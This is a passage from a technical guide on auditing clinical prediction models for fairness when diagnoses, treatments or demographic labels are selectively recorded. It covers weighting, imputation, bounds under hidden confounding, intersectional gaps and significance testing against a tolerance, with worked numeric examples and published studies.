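| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Troponin T (heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| BNP (heart failure) | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| D-dimer (blood clots) | 0.21% | 0.25% |

Black patients had significantly lower testing rates for seven of the nine tests, all except troponin T and D-dimer. The largest gap was 7.5 percentage points, for the basic metabolic panel. In relative terms, the largest significant gap was for arterial blood gas testing, which was about a quarter less common among Black patients.

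This is clear evidence of disparate censorship, but the comparison does not adjust for how sick the patients were or why they came to the hospital. Chang and colleagues accept that it does not prove undertesting, and they suggest statistical methods that estimate how much risk doctors require before testing patients in each group. A simpler warning sign is a higher share of positive results in the group with fewer tests. This suggests that doctors waited for stronger suspicion before testing that group, but a difference in how risk is distributed between the groups can produce the same pattern.

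### Correcting for who was tested

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests know the audit problem as *verification bias*. Patients with a positive result on a new test are more likely to get the definitive one, so confirmed cases make the new test look too sensitive. The classical correction can be applied to a model's flags. The auditor finds the share of tested patients who have the disease, separately for flagged patients (d1) and unflagged patients (d0). Applying these shares to all N1 flagged and N0 unflagged patients gives

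sensitivity = N1 × d1 / (N1 × d1 + N0 × d0)

This correction assumes that doctors are equally likely to test sick and healthy patients with the same flag status. In the example, suppose 200 of the 600 healthy patients in each group have typical symptoms and 400 have atypical ones, and doctors test them at the same rates as sick patients with the same symptoms. Group 2 then has 276 flagged patients. Doctors test 137 of them, and 117 of those tested have the disease. Of the 724 unflagged patients, doctors test 213, and 33 of those tested have it. The corrected sensitivity is 68%, still well above the true 54%. If the auditor does the calculation separately for patients with typical and atypical symptoms and adds up the cases, the result is exactly 54%.

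Weighting gives the same answer. Each tested patient gets the weight

w = 1 / P(T = 1 | A, X, S)

so a confirmed typical case in Group 2 counts as one and a third patients, and a confirmed atypical case counts as eight. The 150 confirmed cases become 160 typical and 240 atypical ones, of which the model flagged 144 and 72. Weighting requires that doctors did not act on signs of disease that the record omits. The auditor can then estimate the testing probabilities from all patients with the same characteristics, whether or not they have the disease. If treatment also affects the outcome, the auditor needs patients who were both untreated and tested, and has to weight them by the probability of both.

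The estimate for Group 2 depends heavily on its 30 confirmed atypical cases. If the model had by chance flagged 12 of them instead of 9, the estimated sensitivity would rise from 54% to 60%. If doctors had tested no atypical cases, weighting could not correct for their absence. The auditor would then estimate a sensitivity of 90% in Group 2 and conclude that the model worked better for this group than for Group 1.

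Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, explain why this problem may be common. Clinicians often follow sharp rules, such as testing only patients with a particular symptom, so many testing probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If all of them are between η and 1 − η, the variance of a weighted estimate can grow in proportion to 1/(η(1 − η)). A hospital could fix this by testing a small random sample of the patients whom doctors would otherwise leave untested. The results would give the auditor information about cases that no statistical method can recover from the existing records.

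### Filling in the missing diagnoses

The auditor can instead predict the missing diagnoses and calculate error rates as if the predictions were recorded diagnoses. As with outcome regression, the predictions should not come from the model under audit. Even a separate model can distort the comparison if its errors differ between groups.

Valdrighi and colleagues derive the size of this distortion for the case in which only flagged people have known outcomes. Let r be the share of a group without a known outcome, and let e be the predicted rate of the outcome among them minus the true rate. If m is the share of the whole group that counts as positive after the predictions are added, then

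measured sensitivity = true sensitivity × (1 − r × e / m)

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. In each group, the model flags 300 patients, including 120 of the sick ones, so its true sensitivity is 60%. Only flagged patients get tested, so the other 80 cases go undiagnosed, and the audit uses predicted diagnoses for the untested patients. If the predictions add all 80 missing cases in one group, measured sensitivity there is 120 of 200, or 60%. If they add only 40 in the other group, measured sensitivity there is 120 of 160, or 75%. The audit would then show a false 15-point gap that comes entirely from the predicted diagnoses.

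Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for measures simpler than sensitivity, the true gap stays within a tolerance if the measured gap and the distortion are each at most half that tolerance. The condition for sensitivity is stricter. The researchers cannot observe prediction errors among people without known outcomes, so they estimate a limit on those errors by weighting the people with known outcomes. Predicting the missing diagnoses therefore still requires tested patients who resemble the untested ones.

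Chang and Wiens propose a method that trains a disease model by repeatedly updating the diagnoses it predicts for untested patients. It starts with a disease model trained on tested patients and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of being tested. Tested patients keep their real result as a label, and untested patients get the disease model's predicted probability. The method then retrains the disease model on these labels and penalizes it when its predictions, multiplied by the chance of testing, disagree with the recorded diagnoses. The labeling and retraining repeat until the results stabilize. For untested patients, the penalty lowers predicted risk more when the chance of testing was high, which offsets the model's tendency to rank undertested patients too low.

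The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, group membership affects who gets tested but not who has the disease. The invented example violates this assumption because 62% of patients with typical symptoms in Group 1 have the disease, compared with 44% in Group 2. The method also provides no information about patients who had no chance of being tested.

On simulated data, Chang and Wiens's method reduced the difference in ranking performance between groups, and its overall ranking performance was no worse than that of the alternatives. Results were similar for sepsis, using real patient records and simulated testing decisions. These results support using the method to train models, but its predicted diagnoses are less suitable for an audit. Its penalty was designed to improve the ranking of patients, and it could lead an auditor to undercount missed cases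 by lowering the predicted risk of some untested patients.

Expert judgment can also fill in missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers models of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a patient's recovery. It proposes using standard metrics for patients whose outcome is certain and experts' estimates for the others. Experts can use details that a prediction model lacks, but a fairness audit also requires their errors to be similar across groups. If they underestimate recovery in the same patients as the treating doctors did, their estimates will hide the disparity.

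### What known prevalence can rule out

An outside estimate of how common the disease is can limit the possible values of sensitivity, even if the auditor doesn't know why doctors tested some patients and not others. Suppose a reliable survey shows that 40% of patients in both groups of the example have the disease, or 400 of 1,000. Doctors confirmed 150 cases in Group 2, so the other 250 must be among the untested patients. The model flagged 117 of the confirmed cases and 139 of the untested patients. At best, all 139 have the disease and sensitivity is 256 of 400, or 64%. At worst, none of them do and it is 117 of 400, or 29%.

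The same calculation for Group 1 gives a range from 59% to 82%. The ranges overlap slightly, so the model's sensitivity could still be equal in both groups. But the ranges show that the recorded sensitivity of 78% in Group 2 must be wrong, which is enough for an auditor to reject the original pass.

Balachandar and colleagues use prevalence to obtain more precise estimates. Their statistical model gives each patient a disease risk that depends on recorded characteristics and on an unrecorded factor, such as visible pain. The chance of testing rises with this risk and can also depend directly on the recorded characteristics, which allows for bias in testing. They fix the average risk across the whole population at the known prevalence. They also assume that at least one characteristic affects testing only through risk. For example, height might not affect whether doctors test for cancer among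 patients with the same risk.

In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and brought them closer to the truth. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, so the result shows that the constraints help when those assumptions hold. The researchers also applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The recorded outcome was a breast cancer diagnosis. The estimated risks predicted diagnoses, and the estimated testing pattern matched known public health policy. Adding the prevalence constraint made the results more plausible.

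This approach is appealing because it allows for unrecorded reasons for testing, which weighting does not. But a fairness audit needs the prevalence in each group, and Balachandar and colleagues assume only that the overall prevalence is known. If the group figures come from diagnoses in the same health system, they will be too low for the undertested group, and the audit will again miss its undiagnosed cases. Surveys that test a random sample of people are a much better source.

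### When the labeled patients are a skewed sample

Dropping untested patients is a form of selection bias. In their work on subgroup evaluation, Pfohl and colleagues examine how selection affects the best possible model for each group. If selection depends only on group membership or on the characteristics the model uses, a model fitted to the selected patients remains calibrated for everyone. If selection depends only on the outcome, the model is miscalibrated, but patients with the same score still have the same risk in every group. If selection depends on both the outcome and group membership, patients with the same score may have different risks in different groups, even if the model is well calibrated among the selected patients.

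In one of their simulations, all healthy patients had an 80% chance of selection, but sick patients had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. A patient with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could learn these risks perfectly from the selected patients and still underestimate the true risk in both groups, and by more in the second.

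Selective testing distorts error rates more easily than calibration. Even if selection depends only on recorded characteristics, average performance among the selected patients generally differs from performance in the whole population. This happened in the invented example, where testing depended only on group membership and recorded symptoms. Good calibration among tested patients therefore doesn't show that the sensitivity measured on them holds for the whole population.

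De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, warn that this kind of error does not shrink as the dataset grows, and that it can make an unfair model look fair or a fair model look unfair. Their correction combines the labeled data with a second dataset that has no outcomes but represents the whole population. It assumes that positive cases consist of several subtypes, like the typical and atypical cases in the example, and that negative cases do too. Each subtype must look the same in both datasets and in every group, though its proportion may differ. The method estimates the true proportions from the unlabeled data and reweights the labeled cases to match.

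This allows the labeled data to be skewed in more ways than many older methods do, and one version works even if the labeled data omit group membership. The researchers applied it to tools that predict whether genetic variants cause disease, and compared the tools' performance across ancestral groups. But the method assumes that the characteristics within each subtype follow a normal distribution, which is hard to justify for health records full of yes-or-no entries. It also can't determine whether patients are sick if their subtype never appears among the labeled cases.

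A developer choosing among many models faces the same problem on a larger scale. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what can be learned from selectively recorded outcomes about the best achievable trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. If the data leave these trade-offs uncertain, a developer may be unable to tell whether making a model fairer would reduce its accuracy.

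### Missing inputs

The model's inputs can be missing too, for example when nobody measured a patient's blood pressure. Most models need a value for every input, so developers fill the gaps, a step called imputation. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes three reasons the gaps may differ between groups. Some patients have less access to care. Guidelines based on one group's symptoms may not prompt the right tests in another. And doctors may record a measurement only when they expect it to be abnormal.

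The researchers simulated each of these situations with 10,000 patients in a majority group and 100 in a minority group. They compared simple imputation, which uses the population median, with MICE, which repeatedly predicts each missing value from the other inputs. They also tested a version of MICE that uses group membership. When the gaps came from limited access to care, the two versions of MICE gave similar overall results, but their c-indexes in the minority group differed by 0.1. Including group membership was better for the minority in this case, but worse when the gaps came from unsuitable guidelines.

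They then predicted deaths among 36,296 intensive-care patients, using 67 laboratory tests from the first day. Hospitals record deaths far more reliably than diagnoses, so this study largely separates the effect of missing inputs from that of missing outcomes. A developer who looked only at overall performance would see almost no difference between the two methods, because the c-index was 0.742 with ordinary MICE and 0.738 with the version that used group membership.

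If the hospital gave extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, adding group membership to the imputation would halve the share of Black patients who received that care and double the gap in false negative rates between Black patients and others. Yet the same method produced the smallest gap between women and men. Imputation can therefore widen the gap between some groups while narrowing it between others, and a good overall result does not show which gaps have widened.

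An auditor should test the model with the imputation method the hospital uses, then repeat the audit with reasonable alternatives. If the developer can still change the model, this comparison may reveal an easy way to reduce a disparity. But Jeanselme and colleagues found no method that was best in every situation, so the results from one hospital do not show which method another should use.

### Missing race or sex labels

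An auditor also needs to know which group each patient belongs to. Dropping patients without a recorded race creates the same kind of problem as dropping untested patients. Suppose a group has 400 patients with a disease. The model flags 240 of the 300 whose race is on record, but only 40 of the other 100, perhaps because their medical records are also less complete. The measured sensitivity would be 80%, when the true figure is 70%.

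Some auditors infer missing race from surnames and addresses. Errors in these inferences make the groups look more alike if they are unrelated to the model's performance. For example, suppose sensitivity is 80% in one group and 60% in another, and 20% of the patients assigned to each group really belong to the other. The measured sensitivities would be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. If the errors are related to the model's performance, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

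Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied a different effect of missing labels, using four prediction tasks based on US census data. The audits compared several methods of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all race and sex labels from these methods changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. But the recommendation changed in 54% of comparisons when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sampled data. An auditor who reported only the 37% could blame missing labels for changes within the audit's ordinary variation.

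This finding helps in judging whether a recommendation is stable, but it doesn't show that error rates in a clinical audit are reliable. Tomar hid the labels only while training and adjusting the models, and used complete labels to evaluate them. A hospital with incomplete records lacks complete labels for evaluation too. It can at least calculate error rates separately for patients with no recorded race, and treat a large difference from the other patients as a warning that its group comparisons may be wrong.

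## Testing the assumptions and bounding the answer

The corrected error rates can be wrong if clinicians acted on signs of risk that the record omits, such as a patient's confusion or unsteady walk. Statisticians call this *hidden confounding*. An auditor cannot rule it out from the audit data, but can work out how strong it would have to be to change the verdict, and can look for better data.

### How hidden confounding distorts the corrected rates

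The direction of the error depends on which patients the clinicians knew more about. In the earlier frailty example, nurses picked out frail patients whom the model had also flagged, and the audit overestimated the model's cFNR in Group 1 (26% instead of 20%).

The error goes the other way when clinicians notice and treat patients whom the model missed. The audit then understates the cFNR, most of all in the group whose clinicians are best at noticing these patients. In the two-group example, staff treated 100 unflagged patients in Group 1. Weighting assumes that 10 of them would have had the bad outcome, because 10% of the untreated unflagged patients did. If staff chose these 100 because they looked ill, and 30 would have had the bad outcome, the true cFNR is 26% (70 of 270), but the audit still reports 20%.

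A comparison between groups can still be roughly accurate when hidden confounding is similar in both. Suppose half the flagged patients in Group 2 are frail too, with the same risks as in Group 1, and nurses visit 70% of the frail patients and 30% of the others. The estimated cFNR in Group 2 rises from 33% to 38%. The estimated gap is then 12 points, close to the true 13, compared with 7 points when nurses acted on frailty only in Group 1.

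Unequal standards for testing cause a related problem. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyzes a hiring manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard. Those who are hired are then more productive than their recorded characteristics suggest, and an algorithm trained on them favors African American applicants. Similarly, if doctors test patients in one group only when they look very ill, the tested patients are sicker than untested patients with the same record. Weighting by the chance of testing would then overstate how common the disease is in that group.

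### What the data allow without further assumptions

An auditor can start by assuming nothing about what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. In the two-group example, the cFNR is lowest if every flagged patient who was treated would have had the bad outcome and no unflagged patient who was treated would have. It is highest if the reverse is true.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
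|---|---|---|
| Treated patients, flagged | 375 | 250 |
| Treated patients, not flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Possible number in need, flagged | 50 to 425 | 100 to 350 |
| Possible number in need, not flagged | 40 to 140 | 80 to 180 |
| Possible cFNR | 9% to 74% | 19% to 64% |
| Possible cFPR | 14% to 56% | 26% to 56% |

The data alone therefore can't show in which group the model misses a larger share of patients in need, and the difference could be large in either direction. Assuming that treatment never harms would not help here, because it adds information only about treated patients who had the bad outcome, and the example includes no such patients.

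These *worst-case bounds* widen as more patients receive the treatment. If staff had treated 95% of the flagged patients in Group 1, only 25 would have been untreated. With 10 bad outcomes among those 25, the weighted cFNR would still be 20%, but the possible range would be 8% to 93%.

### Limiting the hidden confounding

Between assuming no hidden confounding and assuming nothing at all, an auditor can set a limit on it. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop bounds of this kind for error rates and for gaps between groups. One version limits how far the risk of people without a recorded outcome can differ from the risk of similar people with one. For an audit of untreated outcomes, write m for the risk among untreated patients with a given record and flag. The auditor assumes that the untreated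 risk of treated patients with the same record and flag lies between

m / Γ and Γ × m

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding of average risk. If Γ is 2, treated patients could have had between half and twice the risk of similar untreated patients. The next table applies several limits to the two-group example. Its ranges don't account for sampling error, which would widen all of them.

| Limit (Γ) | cFNR, Group 1 | cFNR, Group 2 |
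|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 1.25 | 16.8% to 23.6% | 29.9% to 36.8% |
| 1.5 | 14.5% to 26.8% | 27.2% to 39.8% |
| 2 | 11.4% to 32.4% | 23.1% to 44.4% |
| No limit | 8.6% to 73.7% | 18.6% to 64.3% |

The conclusion that the model serves Group 2 worse holds until Γ reaches about 1.5, where the two ranges meet. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. The auditor has to judge whether hidden confounding could plausibly be that strong. In the frailty example, flagged patients who were treated would have had a 44% risk without treatment, compared with 28% for those who were not treated. That ratio is 1.57, so a single unrecorded trait can cause enough confounding to exceed the breakdown level.

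But strong hidden confounding alone would not overturn the verdict, because the ranges meet only if the confounding runs in opposite directions in the two groups. If treated patients' risk differed from that of similar untreated patients by the same factor throughout both groups, the gap would stay between 11 and 14 points for any factor from one half to two. If the auditor can assume that treated patients were at least as sick as similar untreated ones, the breakdown level rises from 1.5 to 2.2. This is reasonable when staff give visits to the patients they worry about most. It can fail if the patients without visits are those with no stable address, who may also be at the highest risk.

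Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 loan applications at an Australian bank, which had funded about a third of them. They assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones. With no hidden confounding, a credit score had a mean squared error of 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69. The c-index was 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group, but its ranges overlapped almost completely by a Γ of 1.25. The breakdown level therefore depends on the metric, and an auditor should calculate it for the error rates the verdict uses.

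They also show how to set the limits using a substitute outcome that is available for everyone. Suppose that whether a patient is admitted to hospital within a year matches the test result for 90% of tested patients, and that 5% of untested patients are admitted within a year. If the match rate is the same among untested patients, between 5% and 15% of them have the disease. In a fairness audit, the weak point is the assumption that the match rates are equal, which could fail in a group that has trouble getting admitted.

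Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found that small errors in data can make the result of a fairness check mean little. They tested models on 14 standard datasets from fields such as lending, criminal justice and university admissions. On one of them, if up to 5% of outcomes were wrong and 5% of people were missing, the data were consistent with the largest possible gap in equalized odds. Equalized odds was more fragile than either error rate alone, because it fails if either rate differs between groups.

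These are worst cases, and the analysis used only each person's group, outcome and prediction. Other recorded characteristics could narrow the ranges. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make a range misleadingly narrow. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add more to see which ones most affect the result.

An auditor can also report the verdict at each level of confounding, as *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) does for one of its examples. The lower confidence limit of its measure of harm stayed above the tolerance of 0.05 at every level tested, and was about 0.21 at the strongest.

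### Records from before the treatment existed

Researchers can also learn about untreated outcomes from records made before the treatment was available, as Byun and colleagues did in their Paxlovid study. Every outcome in those records is untreated, so doctors' decisions to prescribe the drug could not have distorted the risk estimates.

To apply these estimates to later patients, the researchers assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics had the same untreated risk in both periods. They also assume that within each racial group, patients in need had the same mix of characteristics before and after the drug arrived. The method uses data from the later period on who got the drug, but not on patients' outcomes.

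Knowing the untreated risk limits the possible opportunity rate, which is the share of patients in need who get treated. If 90 of 100 patients would die without a drug and 50 get it, at least 40 of the 50 must be patients who would have died. In general, if a share t of similar patients get the drug and a share r would die without it, the opportunity rate lies between

max(0, t + r − 1) / r and min(1, t / r)

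Applying this to each kind of patient separately can narrow the range considerably. Suppose 100 of 200 patients would die untreated and 100 get the drug. With no other information, the opportunity rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. But suppose we also know that 100 of the patients are old, of whom 90 would die untreated and 90 get the drug, and that among the 100 young patients, 10 would die untreated and 10 get the drug. Then at least 80 of the 90 older patients in need must have received the drug. That is 80 of the 100 patients in need overall, so the opportunity rate is at least 80%.

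The Paxlovid data covered 87,584 eligible outpatients from before the drug was available and 77,412 from afterward. Byun and colleagues excluded sites that treated fewer than 10% of patients, because those sites may have underreported prescriptions. The recorded characteristics were age, diabetes, obesity, heart failure, chronic lung disease, narrowed arteries in the limbs and a previous heart attack.

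| | Got Paxlovid once available | Died, before it was available |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 12.7% | 1.2% |
| Black patients | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Asian patients | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Black patients had the highest death rate before the drug arrived and the lowest treatment rate afterward. But without a limit on hidden confounding, the bounds were useless. Deaths were so rare that the observed treatment rates were possible whether doctors treated every patient in need or none of them.

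The finding of unequal treatment therefore relies on a limit, γ, on the factor by which the chance of treatment can differ between similar patients who would die untreated and those who would survive. The opportunity rate then lies between

t / (r + γ × (1 − r)) and t / (r + (1 − r) / γ)

When deaths are rare, this range runs from roughly t / γ to t × γ. If γ is 1.11, the overall rates in the table imply that doctors treated at least 11.5% of white patients in need and at most 9.0% of Black patients in need. With these raw rates, the two ranges would meet at a γ of about 1.26. The published limit of 1.11 is lower because it also accounts for patients' characteristics and sampling error.

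The study's benchmark for this limit, the factor of 1.09 for diabetes, is somewhat more reassuring than it looks. An unrecorded trait that changes the chance of treatment by a factor of 1.11 would close the gap between Black and white patients only if nearly everyone who would die had it and nearly everyone who would survive did not. A trait that predicts death less well would have to affect treatment more strongly to close the gap.

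But diabetes is only one benchmark, and age would probably be a stricter one. The recorded characteristics also omit vaccination, which lowers the risk of death and may be more common among patients who ask for the drug. The study is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show how much of the gap unrecorded differences explain.

The study audits doctors' treatment decisions, not a risk score, so it cannot show whether any model missed more Black patients. A hospital can use the same idea to audit a score by running its readmission model on records from before the nursing visits began. Every outcome in those records is an untreated one, so the ordinary error rates are the counterfactual error rates. These rates apply to current patients only if the relation between the score and untreated risk has stayed the same in each group. If they differ greatly from the weighted estimates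 for current patients, either this relation has changed or one of the assumptions behind the weighting is wrong.

### Whether a better model exists

Even when the data cannot show how large a gap is, they may show that a better model is possible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* provides a test of whether a model could be on the fairness-accuracy frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is more accurate for one group without being less accurate for the other or less fair. The test favors the existing model by assuming that its prediction is right for every patient whose outcome is missing.

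Suppose the model flags 100 patients of one kind, of whom 60 went untreated and did well, 10 went untreated and did badly, and 30 were treated. Even if all 30 would have done badly without treatment, removing the flags would cause 40 errors instead of 60. If the current model fails the test, the method builds a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are.

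This result could help a hospital decide whether to replace a model, but "fairness" here means flagging a similar share of patients in each group, so the alternative could still have unequal false negative rates. The test also requires each recorded outcome to occur in some patients of every kind, so it doesn't work for a rule that treats everyone above a cutoff. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the test to real data.

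### Randomizing treatment or testing

A treatment lottery removes hidden confounding among the patients who enter it. Hospitals can justify one most easily when there are too few places for everyone who might benefit. A small lottery can also measure Γ. Suppose staff select flagged patients in Group 1 for visits, the hospital randomly withholds the visits from 50 of them, and 30 of those 50 have the bad outcome. Their risk is 60%, compared with 40% among flagged patients staff had not selected, so Γ for flagged patients is about 1.5. The corrected cFNR for Group 1 would then fall from 20% to 15%, if the estimate for unflagged patients is right. With only 50 patients, chance could easily move the measured risk by 10 points in either direction. The hospital would also need a similar lottery in Group 2.

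*Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) shows that even with data from a randomized trial, an analyst can only bound the true and false positive rates for finding people who benefit from treatment, unless the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. An auditor who chose the untreated outcome avoids this problem, because randomization identifies who is at risk without treatment.

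Testing a random sample of patients can reveal diagnoses missing from the data, just as assigning treatment by lottery can reveal what happens to patients without treatment. The results apply only to patients who agree to the test, so the auditor should check whether refusals differ between groups.

### Using differences between clinicians

Hospitals often have something close to a lottery already, because clinicians differ in how readily they treat or test. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the nearly random assignment of judges to bail cases to compare how judges treated people with the same true risk in different groups. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that the shift or day when a patient arrives could play a similar role in hospitals.

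Suppose the 500 flagged patients in Group 1 are split at random between two discharge coordinators. One arranges visits for 60% of patients and the other for 90%. Of the first coordinator's 250 patients, 100 go without visits, and 40 of those have the bad outcome. The untreated risk among these 250 is therefore between 16% (40 of 250) and 76% (190 of 250). Because the split is random, the same range applies to all 500. This narrows the possible cFNR for Group 1 from 9%–74% to 10%–64%.

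The improvement is small because even the first coordinator treats most patients. A coordinator who arranged almost no visits would reveal the untreated risk almost exactly. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull instead extrapolate from the pattern across decision makers. This gives a single answer, but it depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data.

Both approaches cover all the patients whom the clinicians share, but they require assignment to clinicians to be unrelated to risk within each group. They also require that a patient's outcome without treatment not depend on which clinician the patient is assigned. For example, the comparison is misleading if the coordinator who arranges fewer visits also gives better discharge instructions.

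### Reviewing charts

Reading the free-text notes can turn a hidden factor into a recorded one. In the frailty example, an auditor who read the notes of the flagged patients in Group 1 would find that 60% of those who got visits were frail, compared with 20% of those who did not. The auditor can then weight the untreated patients by frailty, counting each frail patient as 10 patients and each non-frail patient as 2.5. The 35 recorded bad outcomes become 200, and the estimated cFNR returns to the correct 20%.

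Reviewers can search the records of untested patients for symptoms that should have prompted a test. Where possible, the model's score and the patient's group can be hidden from them. This helps only when the symptoms were recorded. If clinicians take shorter notes for one group, or dismiss its complaints, the review will find fewer missed cases in that group and make the model look better for that group than it is.

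## Small and overlapping groups, and the audit of a COVID-19 model

A corrected error rate can be too imprecise to judge fairness, even if every assumption behind it holds. The correction relies on the outcomes of untreated patients, and each error rate uses only the patients with one outcome. If a group is small and most of its members were treated, very few patients may be left for estimating the rate. Combining characteristics such as age and race makes this worse because it divides the patients into smaller groups.

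### How many patients the correction uses

Suppose Group 1 in the two-group example had 100 patients instead of 1,000. Staff again treat 75% of the flagged patients and 20% of the others. The estimated cFNR then depends on the nine untreated patients who had the bad outcome. Five were flagged and count as four patients each, and the four who were not flagged count as 1.25 each. The estimate is 5 of 25, or 20%, but it would be 29% if chance had produced three flagged patients instead of five.

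The standard error of this estimate is about 11 percentage points. It would be 8 points if the auditor could see what would happen to all 100 patients without treatment. The missing outcomes therefore reduce precision as much as losing almost half of the patients would.

If staff treated 95% of the flagged patients, the auditor could expect only one untreated flagged patient with a bad outcome, who would count as 20 patients. The chance of having no such patient is more than a third, and the estimated cFNR would then be 100%. It is 20% with one such patient and 11% with two. Wastvedt and colleagues note that their weighting estimator needs at least one untreated patient with every combination of flag and outcome in each group. An auditor who gets an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% should check these counts first.

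### Combining characteristics

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined *intersectionality* to describe the discrimination that Black women face, which she argued is more than the sum of racism and sexism. A risk model can likewise perform badly for a group defined by a combination of characteristics, even if it seems acceptable for each characteristic separately.

Souligne and Subbian found a large difference of this kind when they tested their FairLogue toolkit. They audited a model that predicts whether patients will have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. The data came from 3,880 participants in All of Us, a US research program, and 19% of these participants had the surgery. The table shows the model's sensitivity, measured against recorded surgery.

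| | Women | Men | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| White patients | 78% | 45% | 61% |
| All patients | 72% | 56% | |

The gap in sensitivity was 8 points by race and 17 points by sex, but 33 points between white women and white men. The model was more sensitive for women among white patients and for men among Black patients, so comparing patients by race or sex alone doesn't describe its errors well. The largest gap in false positive rates between groups defined by both race and sex was 15 points, compared with 10 by race and 1 by sex.

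An audit that examines one characteristic at a time can miss most of the excess error in a small combined group. Suppose two characteristics divide patients into one group with 4% of the patients and three with 32% each, as in a simulation by Wastvedt and colleagues. Suppose the model misses 60% of patients in need in the smallest group and 30% in the others, and need is equally common in all four. For each characteristic, the auditor would compare a cFNR of 33% with one of 30%. The 30-point gap would appear as a 3-point gap because the smallest group makes up only a ninth of each larger group that contains it.

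### Three summaries of many gaps

Two age bands and three race categories make six groups, which can be paired in 15 ways. Adding sex makes 12 groups and 66 pairs. Wastvedt and colleagues propose three ways to summarize the gaps. For each pair of groups, the auditor takes the absolute difference in cFNR, and then calculates:

- the *average* of these differences
- the *maximum*, which is the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups
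- the *variance* of the differences, which shows whether a few large gaps stand out from the rest

The same summaries work for cFPR. The next table applies them to two invented models, each with four groups.

| cFNR in the four groups | Average gap | Maximum gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 50% | 15 points | 30 points | 0.027 |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 17 points | 30 points | 0.007 |

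The average and the maximum barely distinguish the two models, but the variance is four times as high for the model in which one group is far from the others. The average gives small and large groups the same weight, but with many groups it can hide a single badly served one. If 11 groups have a cFNR of 20% and a twelfth has 50%, the average gap is only 5 points. The maximum reveals this problem, but chance inflates it more than the other summaries.

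### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose six groups each have 21 untreated patients in need, all with equal weights, and the true cFNR is 30% in every group. The standard error of each estimate is then 10 points. Although the model is fair by this measure, an audit of a typical sample would find an average gap of about 11 points and a maximum gap of about 25.

These summaries also need an unusual method for calculating standard errors. Analysts often use the *bootstrap*, in which they draw many new samples of n patients, with replacement, from the n patients in the data and see how much the measure varies across samples. The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when the true value of a measure is the lowest possible, and these summaries reach their minimum of zero when a model is perfectly fair.

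Wastvedt and colleagues therefore use the *rescaled bootstrap*, which draws smaller samples of m patients. The error in the estimate from the full data is then small compared with the variation between samples. Write Δ for the full-data estimate and Δ* for the estimate in one of the smaller samples. The standard error is

standard deviation of √m × (Δ* − Δ), divided by √n

They tested three ways of computing 90% confidence intervals from the results. When the simulated model was nearly fair and the sample was small, only one, an adapted t-interval, contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

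### Testing against a tolerance

An ordinary significance test takes equality between the groups as its null hypothesis, and a small audit often has too little data to reject it even when the groups differ. Suppose two groups each have 21 untreated patients in need, and the model misses 30% of them in one group and 50% in the other. The test would fail to detect this 20-point gap about 73% of the time. If auditors treated "no significant difference" as proof of fairness, a hospital could get an unfair model through the audit by collecting less data.

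The *unfairness value*, or u-value, is meant to reverse the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that unfairness exceeds a tolerance, δ, that the auditor has chosen. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the patients, leaves everything else unchanged and recalculates the summary. Shuffled labels have no relation to the model's errors, so repeating this many times shows how large the summary would be by chance. The u-value is

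u = share of shuffles in which Δ − Δ(shuffled) > δ

Suppose the average gap is 18 points and the tolerance is 10. If 300 of 1,000 shuffles produce an average gap below 8 points, the u-value is 0.30. A low u-value, such as one below 0.05, counts as evidence that unfairness is within tolerance. Wastvedt and colleagues hope that the test will discourage "ethics washing", because an auditor can no longer declare a model fair just by failing to find a difference.

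The formula does not fully achieve this. A shuffled gap cannot be negative, so with a tolerance of 10 points, any model with a measured gap of 10 points or less gets a u-value of 0, no matter how few patients the audit includes. In the example with 21 patients in need in each group, the true gap is 20 points, but the measured gap would be 10 points or less about 23% of the time by chance. Small samples also make the shuffled gaps larger, which lowers the u-value. A safer rule is to pass a model only if the upper confidence limit for the gap is also within tolerance.

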